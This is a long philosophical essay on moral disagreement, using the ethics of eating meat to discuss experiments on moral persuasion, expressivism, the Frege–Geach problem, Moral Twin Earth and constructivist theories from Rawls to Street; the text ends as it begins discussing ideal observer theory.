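If moral opinions came only from appetite and upbringing, an hour of philosophy should barely change them. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested this in 2017 at the University of California, Riverside. Singer and Cokelet predicted that a class on the ethics of meat would lead students to buy less of it. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change in their purchases, because his earlier research suggested that even professional ethicists behave no better than other professors.

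Researchers divided 1,143 students on large introductory courses into two groups. One group read a short article in which James Rachels argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of animals on factory farms, and then discussed it for 50 minutes. The other group did the same with an article by Peter Singer on giving to charity. About a week later, 43 per cent of the group that discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the other group.

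The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent in the other. Singer and Cokelet's prediction was therefore right, but the groups did not differ on another measure. Among students who used a $10 restaurant voucher they had been given, only 10 per cent in each group chose a meal without meat.

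It is less clear that Rachels's argument caused the change. Vegetarians led all the discussions about meat, and many students watched at least part of an optional film with footage from factory farms. Scientific American reported that Schwitzgebel suspected social influence had mattered most, the film next and rational argument least, while his co-authors gave reason a bigger role. The psychologist Nina Strohminger doubted that the effect would last.

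The same team therefore ran a second experiment in 2019, with 730 students, in which only some of the discussion leaders were vegetarians and only half the classes saw the film. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 per cent before the class to 54 per cent after it. It rose about as much without the film as with it, and opinions changed even among students whose discussion leader said that he or she ate meat. This makes it more plausible that the argument helped change students' opinions.

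Meat's share of the larger purchases fell from 51 to 42 per cent, while it stayed constant among 226 students who had not taken the courses. But the researchers had receipts for only 113 students who had taken them, too few to measure a small effect precisely. Students were also still subject to social influence. At the end of each class, they could pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and the proportion who did so ranged from 5 to 79 per cent across classes. One discussion leader said that a student had stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest.

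Other researchers have had mixed results. After Andrew Jalil and colleagues taught economics students about meat's effects on health and the climate, the share of the students' campus meals with meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe the effect as fading by the end of the academic year, but Hankins and colleagues report that a later follow-up found a 5.6 percentage point reduction that lasted three years.

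Hankins and colleagues also ran two small experiments in Britain. In one, which had only 39 participants, 73 per cent of those who had watched a film about the environmental harm caused by meat used a café voucher for a meal without meat, compared with 29 per cent of those who had watched a film about renewable energy. In the other, with 102 students, about 20 per cent of those who saw a film on the environment or on ethics chose a vegan dinner, and nobody in the comparison group did. Neither film had a statistically significant effect on its own. Faunalytics' *Convincing People To Stop Eating Meat Isn’t Easy* summarises a review of many such attempts, which found mostly small effects and described reducing meat consumption as an unsolved problem.

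The environmental film shows that people can change what they eat without changing their view of animals. Someone who already cares about the climate needs only a new non-moral belief about cattle to change their diet. The Riverside classes may have worked similarly, since students who learned how factory farms treat pigs could apply a principle they already held against needless suffering. The experiments did not separate the effects of learning facts from those of changing principles.

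They also did not show that students follow *good* arguments. No class read an essay in favour of eating meat, although the discussion leaders covered both sides. If a clever essay by Carruthers moved opinion by 15 percentage points in the other direction, the results would be evidence that students are easy to persuade, not that they are approaching the truth. The article on charity does not even seem to have persuaded its readers, who were slightly less inclined than the other students to give up expensive luxuries.

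### What makes an influence a bias?

Realists who blame self-interest for moral disagreement will find the experiments with beef and lamb encouraging. But calling an influence a bias implies that it leads people away from something, and realists need to say what that is.

A cow's capacity to suffer does not change when someone puts roast beef on a table, so if a person's estimate of it changes, at least one of the estimates is wrong. The experiments do not show which one, because students who imagine a cow in a meadow may overestimate its mental capacities. To find out, we would need independent evidence about cows, of the kind biologists try to collect.

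Moral status is a harder case. People thought a cow mattered less after eating dried beef. A realist can say that eating the beef led them away from the truth about how much a cow matters, but this assumes there is such a truth, which is the point in dispute. A critic can call the effect a bias without assuming that such a truth exists, because hardly anyone thinks that having just eaten beef is a reason to care less about cows. People who discovered the influence would therefore reject it by their own standards.

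Similarly, a wine judge who prefers a wine because its label shows a high price is biased, since judges are supposed to go by taste. We can say this without believing that some wines are better than others regardless of anyone's palate.

Vegetarians have motives too, and Jacobs and colleagues suggest that they may be inclined to exaggerate animals' minds to defend the animals' moral standing. A referee for their paper cited evidence against this from a study in which vegetarians and meat-eaters had largely the same tendency to *underestimate* animals' minds. But that evidence does not show whether the vegetarian's pity for pigs is a bias. Singer would say that it helps her notice an interest that the farmer overlooks, whereas Carruthers would say that it leads her to treat pigs as if they were parties to an agreement. Each relies on his own moral theory to decide whether her pity is a bias,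 so we cannot use the charge of bias to decide which theory is right.

A taste for meat also cannot explain every disagreement about animals. Singer and Regan both gave up meat, so neither had to excuse eating it, and both campaigned against factory farms. They had much the same reason to think well of animals, but they never agreed about whether a great enough benefit could justify harming an animal.

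## Is a moral dispute a clash of beliefs or a clash of attitudes?

When followers of Cassini argued with followers of Newton about the shape of the earth, they were talking about the same thing and could not both be right. Singer and Regan seem to disagree in the same way about whether a great enough benefit could justify harming a pig. But they judge by such different standards that they may mean different things by "wrong", or the word may not describe anything.

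### The cinema and the symphony

In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson gave the example of two people planning an evening. One says, "Let's go to a cinema", and the other wants to go to the symphony. They disagree because they want incompatible things and neither is content to leave the other's preference alone, though neither has said anything that the other thinks false. Stevenson called this disagreement in interest, and later disagreement in attitude. He distinguished it from disagreement in belief, in which one person believes something that the other disbelieves.

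Stevenson thought that moral disputes are essentially disagreements in attitude. In his view, a man who says that stealing is wrong is mainly trying to get his listener to disapprove of it too. Older theories took such a man to be reporting that he or other people disapprove, and Stevenson compared the difference between those theories and his own to that "between describing a desert and irrigating it".

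Facts still matter, because what people want depends partly on what they believe. The person who prefers the cinema may mention that Greta Garbo is in the film, and the other may reply that Toscanini is conducting. A vegetarian who describes how a farm keeps its sows likewise hopes that a listener who already dislikes cruelty will turn against the farm. But agreement about the facts ends the dispute only if the two people's attitudes come to agree too. Stevenson imagined a sympathetic man and a cold one who know every consequence of giving public money to the unemployed and still disagree about whether it would be good. He thought no rational method could settle their dispute, though the sympathetic man might change the other's feelings by describing poverty movingly enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Yale apparently denied him tenure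 for reaching conclusions like this one during the Second World War.

A moral dispute can also end while people still disagree about the facts. Suppose the vegetarian and a farmer both come to oppose fish farms. She opposes them because she thinks fish suffer. He still doubts that fish feel anything, but opposes the farms because they pollute a river. On Stevenson's account, they no longer have a moral dispute about these farms. This may seem wrong, because she thinks the farms wronged the fish and he doesn't. But Stevenson could reply that their attitudes would still differ towards a fish farm that polluted nothing.

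Stevenson's account of which facts are relevant is less convincing. He held that a fact bears on a moral dispute if it is likely to change somebody's attitude. Suppose a man loses his sympathy for vegetarians when he hears that Hitler avoided meat. By Stevenson's test, Hitler's diet would be relevant to whether it is wrong to kill pigs, though it is no reason for either answer. An attitude theory needs some way to distinguish good reasons from facts that merely change people's attitudes.

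### Wrong even if everyone approved

The best-known defenders of this approach today are the expressivists Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard. Neither thinks that ordinary moral talk is confused. Blackburn tries to show that someone who starts only with attitudes can justifiably talk of moral truths, contradictions and mistakes, as realists do. He calls this project quasi-realism.

Contradiction is a problem for the view that moral disputes are clashes of attitudes, because a fan who cheers a team and then boos it is fickle but has not contradicted herself. Gibbard therefore compares moral judgements to plans. Roughly, a person who judges it wrong to kill pigs for food rules it out in her plans for every situation of that kind, including ones she will never face. A vegetarian in a city can decide what to do if she were a farmer with a pig to sell. A farmer who plans to kill the pig disagrees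 with her, since nobody in that situation could follow both plans.

Suppose everybody, including the vegetarian, came to approve of cruelty to pigs. Crude subjectivism implies that cruelty would then be fine. Blackburn can say that it would still be wrong. The vegetarian has to judge the imagined case with the attitudes she has now, and she objects to cruelty because of the pain, which the pigs would feel whatever people thought. Gibbard can say that she plans not to be cruel even if she loses her sympathy, much as a sober man plans not to drive home after drinking, however confident he feels by then. Expressivists can treat "cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone thought" as itself a moral judgement, and make it as sincerely as realists do.

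Expressivists find it harder to explain error. On Blackburn's account, when the vegetarian admits that she may be mistaken about pigs, she allows that some improvement in her outlook, such as more knowledge or steadier sympathy, might change her mind. The philosopher Andy Egan objected in 2007 that, on this account, she could not suppose that a conviction of hers was mistaken if it would survive every improvement, though she could easily suppose this of someone else's. An expressivist can reply that her standards of improvement might need improving too. Even so, the astronomers could make sense of a more radical error, in which every method, however refined, gave the wrong shape for the earth.

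Expressivists can also accept that people call moral claims true. On a modest view of truth, saying it is true that killing pigs is wrong is just saying that killing pigs is wrong. The survey participants who treated moral sentences as true or false are therefore weaker evidence for cognitivism than they first appear. Realists and expressivists still differ in how they explain moral thinking. Realists explain it by the facts that moral beliefs are about, while expressivists explain it by attitudes and the ordinary things people have attitudes towards.

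Expressivists must also say which attitude a moral judgement expresses. Björnsson observes in *The significance of ethical disagreement for theories of ethical thought and talk* that variation in people's moral judgements is a problem for expressivism as well as for cognitivism. One vegetarian feels rage outside a slaughterhouse and another feels sad. A third thinks meat is wrong but feels little and occasionally eats a bacon sandwich. All three seem to make the same judgement, but they share no obvious feeling, and the third doesn't seem to plan to avoid meat.

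### If killing pigs is wrong

A more technical problem comes from sentences in which people use the word "wrong" without condemning anything. The British philosopher Peter Geach raised it in the 1960s and credited the underlying point to the German logician Gottlob Frege, so philosophers call it the Frege–Geach problem. Consider this argument:

1. It is wrong to kill pigs for food.
2. If it is wrong to kill pigs for food, it is wrong to pay a butcher to do it.
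3. So it is wrong to pay a butcher to kill pigs for food.

Anyone who accepts the two premises has to accept the conclusion. According to expressivists, a person who asserts the first premise expresses opposition to killing pigs. But a farmer who sees nothing wrong with killing pigs can accept the second premise, which repeats the first premise's words without expressing opposition. If the meaning of those words is the opposition they express, they mean something different in each premise. The argument would then depend on an ambiguity, like one that starts with river banks and ends with banks that lend money.

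Stevenson's theory of meaning suggests part of an answer. He thought that a word's emotive meaning is a lasting tendency, like coffee's power to stimulate, which coffee has even if someone drinks it and falls asleep. "Wrong" could keep its tendency to express opposition even in an "if" clause, where nobody is expressing opposition. This would give the word a constant meaning, but it doesn't explain why the conclusion follows.

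In 1984 Blackburn suggested that the second premise expresses an attitude towards a combination of attitudes. Someone who accepts it disapproves of opposing the killing of pigs without also opposing paying the butcher. A woman who accepted both premises but not the conclusion would therefore have a combination of attitudes that she condemns. Critics replied that her failing would be moral, not logical. A man who condemns envy and envies his brother also fails by his own standards, but he does not contradict himself.

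Gibbard's answer is more promising. He treats each judgement as ruling out some of the complete plans that a person could adopt. In this case there are four:

| Plan | "It is wrong to kill pigs" | "If it is wrong to kill pigs, it is wrong to pay a butcher to do it" |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid both | Allows | Allows |
| Avoid killing pigs, but feel free to pay a butcher | Allows | Rules out |
| Feel free to kill pigs, but avoid paying a butcher | Rules out | Allows |
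| Feel free to do both | Rules out | Allows |

The only plan that both premises allow is to avoid both acts, and anyone with that plan accepts the conclusion. The farmer can accept the second premise because it allows his own plan, in the last row. Gibbard handles mixtures of moral and factual claims by pairing each plan with a complete description of how the world might be.

This solution assumes that avoiding an act conflicts with feeling free to do it, a conflict that is harder to explain than it looks. The philosopher Nicholas Unwin pointed out that "not" can go in three places in the sentence "She thinks killing pigs is wrong". She may *not think* that it is wrong, perhaps because she has never considered it. She may think that it is *not wrong*. Or she may think that *not killing* pigs is wrong. But "She disapproves of killing pigs" has only two places for "not". She may not disapprove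 of killing them, or she may disapprove of not killing them, and neither corresponds to her thinking that killing pigs is not wrong.

Expressivists can add another attitude, such as tolerance of killing pigs, but they then have to explain why nobody can consistently tolerate and disapprove of the same act. Cognitivists can say that the corresponding beliefs cannot both be true. Gibbard replies that everyone has to assume some kind of conflict between states of mind, and that he assumes disagreement between plans. This is a fair defence, but expressivists who use it assume part of what Geach asked them to explain.

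### Scalps and water

Expressivists have an advantage in explaining how people can disagree even when they apply moral words to very different things. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the English philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals. Like him, the cannibals use the word "good" to commend people, but they apply it to people who are bold and collect a lot of scalps, while he applies it to the meek and gentle.

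The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how Hare used such cases against the view that "good" describes something. If the word refers to a property, the missionary and the cannibals seem to use it for different properties. A cannibal who says "Scalp collectors are good" and the missionary who says "Scalp collectors are not good" could then both be right. Yet they plainly disagree, because both use the word to commend. Hare concluded that moral disagreements are more like clashes between commands than conflicts of belief.

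The argument works best if we should interpret people so that most of what they say is true. A realist can reject this principle. A flat-earther says many false things about the earth, but we do not conclude that he is talking about some other object that is flat.

The realist Richard Boyd's theory of how words refer allows for this much error, and he modelled it on words such as "water". *'Good' On Twin Earth* (Sayre-McCord, 1997) summarises an argument by G. E. Moore that had made moral words seem unlike these. Suppose someone defines "good" as "what we desire to desire". A person who understands all these words can still ask whether what we desire to desire is good. Moore thought that some such question would remain open whatever definition anyone proposed, and concluded that goodness is not a natural property. But people who understood the word "water" could also once ask whether water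 was H2O, even though it is. Two expressions can refer to the same thing without having the same meaning, so goodness might be a natural property even if no definition of the word "good" could show this.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam used an imaginary planet to show how the word "water" gets its reference. Twin Earth is almost exactly like the earth, but the clear liquid in its rivers, which people there call "water", has a different chemical structure, XYZ. Putnam argued that this liquid is not water, even though it looks and tastes the same, because our word refers to the kind of liquid found around us and theirs to the kind found around them.

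Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, quote Boyd's version of this idea. Roughly, a word refers to a kind of thing if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that kind. These processes may include recognising easy cases, passing on true beliefs and deferring to experts. When they have this effect, Boyd says that the kind *regulates* the use of the word. On this view, people can be badly mistaken about goodness and still be talking about it, just as people who thought water was an element were still talking about H2O. If the same property regulates how the vegetarian and the farmer use "wrong", they are talking about the same thing and cannot both be right about pigs.

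### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, the American philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons turned Putnam's thought experiment against Boyd. Their argument can be applied to pigs:

1. Suppose that one natural property regulates the use of "wrong" on earth: an act has it if some alternative would have produced more happiness.
2. On Moral Twin Earth, a different property regulates the use of "wrong": an act has it if it breaks certain duties, including a duty not to kill animals for food.
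3. The word plays the same part in life on both planets. People generally avoid what they call wrong, blame others for it and consider it when deciding what to do.
4. A visitor from earth says it is not wrong to kill a contented pig painlessly and raise another in its place. Her host on Moral Twin Earth says it is wrong.
5. According to Boyd's theory, they are referring to different properties, so both statements can be true and neither contradicts the other.
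6. But the visitor and her host seem to disagree. So Boyd's theory seems to be wrong about moral words.

The case is a problem for Boyd because moral words seem to work differently from "water". Travellers between the earth and Putnam's planet might argue about whether water is H2O, but once they had tested both liquids, they could call one "water" and the other "twin water" and have nothing left to argue about. The visitor and her host could also find out which property regulates each planet's use of "wrong" and give the properties different names, but they would still be at odds over whether to kill the pig. Sayre-McCord says that Horgan and Timmons conclude that we should translate moral words by looking at how they guide action, not at what regulates their use.

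Horgan and Timmons think there may be similar cases on earth. Putnam wrote that a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, considered all government spending on welfare impermissible and thought public schools morally wrong. Horgan and Timmons doubt that more information or clearer thinking would have led the two men to agree. If their standards differed so much that different properties regulated their use of moral words, Boyd would have to say that they were talking past each other, and his theory, which was meant to make morality as objective as chemistry, would have led to relativism. The same would apply to Singer and Regan.

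Boyd has a better answer to these cases than to Moral Twin Earth. Singer and Regan learned the word "wrong" from the same community, and they may defer to a shared practice that one property regulates, even if one of them misdescribes that property. Horgan and Timmons rule out that answer there by stipulating that different properties regulate the two planets' moral words.

Some realists question whether the visitor and her host really disagree. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that Horgan and Timmons leave out too much detail, and that the case loses its force once someone fills it in. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* defends the original judgement against critics who blame it on hidden details or the limits of what readers know.

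### Can realists explain the disagreement?

Other realists accept that the visitor and her host disagree and look for a better theory of reference. Ralph Wedgwood has developed one such theory, in which a moral word's practical role fixes what it refers to. "Wrong" refers to whatever property makes it correct to use the word in that role, for example to rule out acts when deciding what to do. Since the word has the same role on both planets, it refers to the same property on both.

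This gives a natural description of the dispute over meat. The vegetarian and the farmer apply "wrong" to different acts, but both use it to rule things out, so they contradict each other about pigs. It is harder to explain how the word's role determines which property it refers to. Singer's supporters would say that it is correct to rule out acts that cause needless suffering, and Regan's that it is correct to rule out acts that violate rights. The word can refer to one property and not the other only if there is a fact about which of them is right. A realist believes in such facts, but an opponent will say that the theory assumes them.

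The proposal also treats moral words as a special case. Nobody thinks the practical role of "water" fixes what it refers to, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory designed only for moral words can look ad hoc. Non-naturalists may mind this less, since they already think moral properties are unlike any others.

A more general theory, *reference magnetism*, comes from the American philosopher David Lewis. It holds that some properties are more natural than others, because they mark real divisions in the world, and that words tend to refer to the most natural property that roughly fits their use. People have often mistaken iron pyrites for gold, but "gold" still refers to the element, because the element is a far more natural kind than a mixture of the element and its lookalikes. If one moral property were far more natural than its rivals, the word "wrong" could likewise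 refer to it on both planets, and people on at least one planet would be making mistakes about it.

This theory would let Singer and Regan contradict each other about meat, but it does not show which of them is right. Chemists can explain what makes gold a natural kind, but nobody has a comparable way to find out whether causing needless suffering is a more natural property than violating a right. Even if somebody did, the result might not matter to the farmer. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, borrows an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund about two communities that use "tasty" for different foods. If everything one community calls tasty contained a certain chemical element, its word would refer to the more natural property, but nobody would infer that this community has better taste in food.

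Realists can also say that the parties use "wrong" for different properties but disagree about what the word *should* mean. The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call such disputes *metalinguistic negotiations*. For example, the astronomers who argued about whether Pluto was a planet agreed about its size and orbit, and much of their argument was about how to use the word "planet".

Parts of the dispute over animals fit this description. A campaigner with a "Meat is murder" placard knows that the law does not count slaughter as murder. She wants people to call the killing of pigs murder and to feel the same horror at it. But suppose she and the farmer agreed to use two words, "wrong-for-suffering" and "wrong-by-rights". They would no longer disagree about words, and he would still send his pigs to slaughter, which she opposes.

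The account also relies on the word "should", since on this view the vegetarian and the farmer disagree about what "wrong" should mean. Unless they mean the same thing by "should", the problem that Moral Twin Earth raised for "wrong" comes back. But if they do, the realist has to explain how they share that meaning, and the account was supposed to make such an explanation unnecessary.

Realists could instead say that the visitor and her host clash only in their attitudes, not in their beliefs. This is consistent with realism, since realists agree that people usually have strong attitudes about what they think is wrong. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* makes a proposal of this kind, combining realism about moral judgements with expressivism about the final "ought" with which a person decides what to do. But then realism no longer explains why people on the two planets see themselves as disagreeing,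 and the rival theory provides the best explanation.

Clarke-Doane thinks that a problem would remain even if realists found a perfect theory of reference. He agrees with the British philosopher Timothy Williamson that the people on both planets may be stating mind-independent truths. The visitor may know that killing the pig is not wrong, and also that it is "twin-wrong", which is what her host means by "wrong". She still has to decide whether to kill it because, as Blackburn puts it, "For any fact, there is a question of what to do about it". Knowing which property her own word refers to doesn't settle the question, since she could choose to be guided by the other property.

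A realist can reply that someone who knows an act is wrong, and still wonders whether to do it, is weak-willed or has not understood the word "wrong". Clarke-Doane answers that people on the other planet could say the same about anyone who knows an act is twin-wrong. He thinks there are moral facts, and his argument does not show otherwise, but it does show that moral questions differ from geographical ones. Suppose people on some other planet used "flat" for anything that looks level to a person standing on it. We could agree that the earth is flat in their sense and not in ours, and a navigator who understood both senses could set a course without choosing between them.

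## Could moral truths be constructed rather than discovered?

Blackburn says that every fact leaves open what to do about it. If so, moral questions may be practical questions, that is, questions about what to do. Constructivists think they are, but they also think these questions have correct answers, which follow from the standpoint of the people who have to decide. Killing a pig for food could then be wrong even if its wrongness is not a fact like the shape of the earth.

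Many ordinary facts depend on minds, yet people can still be wrong about them. A £20 note is worth £20 only because people accept it. But someone may try to spend an old paper one without knowing that the Bank of England withdrew them in 2022, and a good forgery may deceive everyone who ever handles it. In chess, castling while in check is illegal even if neither player knows the rule. People can also make up rules whose consequences nobody knows. They played draughts for centuries before a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer proved in 2007 that neither player can force a win.

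Constructivists think morality depends on what people *would* accept if they reasoned in a certain way from a certain standpoint. It therefore depends on minds somewhat differently from money, which depends on what people actually accept. Constructivists disagree with one another about both the standpoint and the reasoning.

### Rawls's fair conditions

The word "constructivism" entered moral theory with lectures that the American philosopher John Rawls published in 1980, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011). Rawls thought that political debate stalls when each side claims to know the moral truth and accuses the other of failing to recognize it. He wanted a kind of objectivity that people could use without first settling who knows the truth.

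*A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) describes how Rawls used gambling as a model for justice. If people make a series of fair bets, the way the money ends up is fair, whatever it is, because there is no separate standard by which it could be unfair. Rawls contrasted this with a criminal trial, where the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, and a jury that follows every rule can still reach the wrong verdict. Surveying is like the trial, because the earth had its shape before anyone went to Lapland to measure it. If Rawls is right, justice is like the bets, and the outcome of a fair procedure is just because the procedure was fair.

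In Rawls's procedure, people choose the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents, sex or religion, so nobody can favour himself. Rawls argued that they would choose equal basic liberties for all, and would allow inequalities of wealth only if everyone had a fair chance of the better positions and the worst-off benefited. A rich man who thinks a tax unjust may be mistaken, because he may be relying on interests that the veil would have hidden from him.

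Rawls thought cruelty to animals was wrong, but he did not extend his principles of justice to them. Donald VanDeVeer, and later Mark Rowlands, proposed that the veil of ignorance should also hide the chooser's species. A person who might turn out to be a sow would be unlikely to let farmers keep sows in crates too narrow to turn around in. So the verdict on pigs depends on whether the veil hides species, and the choosers cannot decide that, because someone has to settle it before they choose.

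### Scanlon's reasonable objections

The American philosopher Thomas Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it goes against every set of principles that nobody could reasonably object to. He assumes that the people concerned all want principles that could support an "informed, unforced, general agreement".

Objections come from individuals, and Scanlon does not add them together. In his best-known example, equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him painful electric shocks. To rescue him, people would have to interrupt a World Cup match that many others are watching. Scanlon thinks they should rescue Jones at once, because no single viewer's objection to missing part of the match is nearly as strong as Jones's objection to the shocks, however many viewers there are.

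A pig cannot reject a principle, so Scanlon considered letting a trustee object on its behalf. The other option he considered was that hurting animals is wrong only in a broader sense than the one his test defines. With a trustee, confining sows in crates looks hard to defend, because each shopper would have to weigh a slightly cheaper joint of pork against a sow's whole life. A painless death after a good life is harder to judge. The trustee could object to the death, but a ban on pig farming would mean that most such pigs never lived.

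Scanlon's theory explains wrongness by what people could reasonably reject, but somebody still has to judge which objection is stronger. Scanlon is not a constructivist about the strength of reasons. He denies that any procedure makes it true that a sow's suffering is a stronger reason than the money a shopper saves. He starts from such truths about reasons, so when two people weigh the reasons differently, they disagree about something that agreement doesn't create.

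### Korsgaard's argument from agency

Rawls and Scanlon start from people who already care about living with others on fair terms. Christine Korsgaard wants an argument that also binds people who do not. She holds a view she calls procedural realism, that moral questions have answers "because there are correct procedures for arriving at them". Other realists think a procedure is correct because it leads to truths that exist independently of it.

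In *The Sources of Normativity*, lectures she gave in 1992, Korsgaard begins with a difference between people and other animals. Other animals pursue what they want, but a person can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. While she is reflecting, she cannot decide to act without an answer. To answer, she needs a principle she adopts herself, since she could question any command that came from outside.

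Korsgaard takes from Kant the test of whether a person could will her principle as a law. Whether a principle passes depends on how the act and its purpose fit together. I may keep my own weapon because I want it, but I may not refuse to return yours for that reason. I may, however, refuse because you have gone mad and may hurt someone. The same act can therefore be right or wrong depending on its purpose, and wanting the weapon is the purpose in both a good case and a bad one, so we can't judge by the act or the purpose alone.

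But a law for whom? An egoist's principle covers only his own interests, and a gangster's may cover only his family. Korsgaard admits that at this stage there is "still an element of relativism in the system". The rest of the argument tries to remove it:

1. A person can act only if she takes something to be a reason.
2. What she takes to be a reason depends on some description under which she values herself, such as mother, farmer or citizen. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity.
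3. She could give up any one of these identities, but if she gave up all of them she would have no reason to do anything.
4. She needs them because she is human, a creature that has to have reasons in order to act. So in valuing any of them she also values her own humanity.
5. Other people have the same humanity, so she has to value it in them too.

If this argument works, a Mafioso is making a mistake in reasoning. He values himself as a loyal member of his family but treats other people's humanity as worthless, even though his own humanity is what makes his loyalties matter.

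Critics have attacked the fourth step because something can be necessary for value without having any value itself. Bravery requires danger, for example, but that does not make danger good. The fifth step is also doubtful because an egoist can say that his humanity matters to him and yours to you. Korsgaard answers that reasons, like the meanings of words, are not private, so if my pain gives me a reason, it can give you one. But an egoist may understand your reason without accepting that it is now his.

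Enoch objects more generally that even if Korsgaard is right about what it takes to be an agent, someone could ask why he should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", who does much the same things without the commitments. The usual reply is that he cannot opt out, since asking for reasons is already something agents do. Enoch compares this to being unable to leave a game of chess, when you might still have no reason to care about checkmate.

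Korsgaard's view seems to offer little to pigs, which do not reflect on their reasons, and Kant himself concluded that people owe animals nothing directly. Korsgaard considers this objection in *Valuing Our Humanity* and summarises her answer in *Précis of fellow creatures* (2022). She argues that people who act for reasons see themselves as able to make laws for themselves and others, which pigs cannot do. But they also see themselves as creatures whose good is worth pursuing, simply because things can be good or bad for them. Things can be good or bad for a pig too. Sebo (2019) summarises her conclusion as the claim that anyone who values anything at all must value all sentient beings as ends.

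Korsgaard concludes that people should not eat animals, and that "so-called humane farming" does not make it permissible. She also rejects experiments on animals. She does not think one creature's loss can be set against other creatures' gains, because whatever is good is good *for* someone. Her verdicts are therefore close to Regan's, although her starting point is closer to that of Carruthers, who thinks we owe pigs nothing directly. A defender of Kant can reply that when people value their own animal nature, they value it as the nature of a rational being. If reflection on agency led Kant and Korsgaard to opposite conclusions about pigs, at least one of them made a mistake. Her theory allows for such mistakes, but the disagreement makes this kind of reflection look less decisive than measuring a degree of latitude.

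### The coherent Caligula

Sharon Street writes, in agreement with Korsgaard, that "things are valuable ultimately because we value them, not the other way around." But she doubts that merely valuing something commits anyone to morality. In her view, which she calls Humean constructivism after the Scottish philosopher David Hume, a person's reasons are whatever follows from that person's own values together with the non-moral facts.

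Street explains this with two simple creatures, one that values only survival and one that values only its own death. Neither value is a mistake, because neither creature has any other value to judge it by. If both find a poisonous plant, the first has a reason not to eat it and the second has a reason to eat it, whether or not they know it is poisonous.

This leaves room for two kinds of error. A person can be wrong about the facts, as the first creature would be if it mistook the plant for food, or she can hold a value that fails by the standard of her other values. A few rules hold for everyone, but Street thinks they are only part of what it is to value something. Suppose a man says he absolutely must be home by midnight and knows that the last train is the only way to get there. If he sees no reason whatever to catch it, he does not really believe that he must be home.

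Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula shows where Street and Korsgaard disagree. This Caligula has all the facts, makes no error of reasoning, and values making other people suffer above everything else. Korsgaard has to say that such a man is impossible, because anyone who values torture is committed to valuing humanity and so contradicts himself. Street thinks he is possible and has good reason to torture people. On her view, other people have good reason to lock him up, but they cannot truthfully tell him that he has overlooked something.

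Many readers take this as a refutation of Street. She replies that realists are no better off. If truths about value were independent of everyone's attitudes, she argues, we would have no reason to think that we had found them and Caligula had not, unless we assumed our own values. She compares such confidence to insisting that you have won the New York Lottery. *moral lottery* (2011), a post on a philosophy blog, objects that although lottery tickets have equal chances, realists need not start by giving Caligula's outlook the same chance of being right as their own. That is fair, but they can defend those unequal odds only with the values in question.

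James Lenman, who also follows Hume, wants to rule Caligula out. He says people work out their reasons together in a lasting community, and that Caligula's failure is political, not a flaw in his reflection. This explains why no community could accept him as a partner, but it gives Caligula a reason to change only if he wants to belong to one.

Street's account suits the argument about meat better than it suits Caligula, because hardly any farmer values suffering. Suppose a farmer thinks that nobody should hurt a dog for a trivial benefit, and can find no difference between dogs and pigs that he thinks matters. Then he may be wrong, by his own standards, to keep pigs in crates, and a vegetarian can show him this without claiming any special access to moral truth. Her argument may not work if he cares about pigs only as property.

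Greif doubts that Street can say even this much. In his example, Joe values both long-term health and smoking, and each value counts against the other. Street says Joe should start from the value he holds more strongly. Greif points out that if Joe started from the weaker one, he would still be valuing something, though perhaps foolishly, so Street's rule does not follow from what valuing is. A woman who loves bacon and pities pigs has the same problem. Unless some rule ranks her values, her standpoint may imply nothing definite.

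### The realist's dilemma

Shafer-Landau argues that every constructivist faces a version of the question Socrates put to Euthyphro. Either moral assumptions shape the procedure that is supposed to produce moral truths, or they do not. If they do, they must come from somewhere other than the procedure. If they don't, nothing prevents the procedure from yielding monstrous results.

Rawls is open to the first charge, since his veil of ignorance already treats people as free and equal. Scanlon relies on a prior idea of what is reasonable, and admits that his theory does not construct it. Street makes the same complaint about both, but she accepts the other side of the dilemma, so she has to accept what her view implies about Caligula. Only Korsgaard tries to escape the dilemma, by deriving moral conclusions from something no agent can avoid, and her success depends on the two disputed steps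 in her argument.

Zhou (2015), in *Can Rawls' Constructivism Avoid the Euthyphro Dilemma?*, argues that some versions of constructivism, Rawls's in particular, are not open to these criticisms. Rawls's defenders do have more options than the dilemma suggests, because a starting assumption can come from outside the procedure without being a mind-independent truth. In 1980 Rawls offered his principles as the most reasonable ones for people with a certain history and public culture, who already think of each other as equals. Lenman explains the starting assumptions by people's attitudes, as an expressivist would. But then someone who does not share the assumption of equality, or who shares it but has never thought of applying it to pigs, has no reason yet to accept the result.

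Realists also leave something unexplained. Shafer-Landau writes that when certain facts are reasons, "there won't be any illuminating explanation" of what makes them so. Korsgaard complains that this fails to explain what most needs explaining, which is why a fact about wrongness should have any authority over the person who learns it. So although the dilemma shows that Rawls and Scanlon have not explained all moral truth by agreement, it does not show that constructivists have to take more for granted than realists do.

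### Ideal observers and colours

Other philosophers have explained moral truth in terms of people's reactions, rather than an agreement or an argument from agency. In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is wrong if an ideal observer would disapprove of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, has no stake in the outcome, is calm and consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being.

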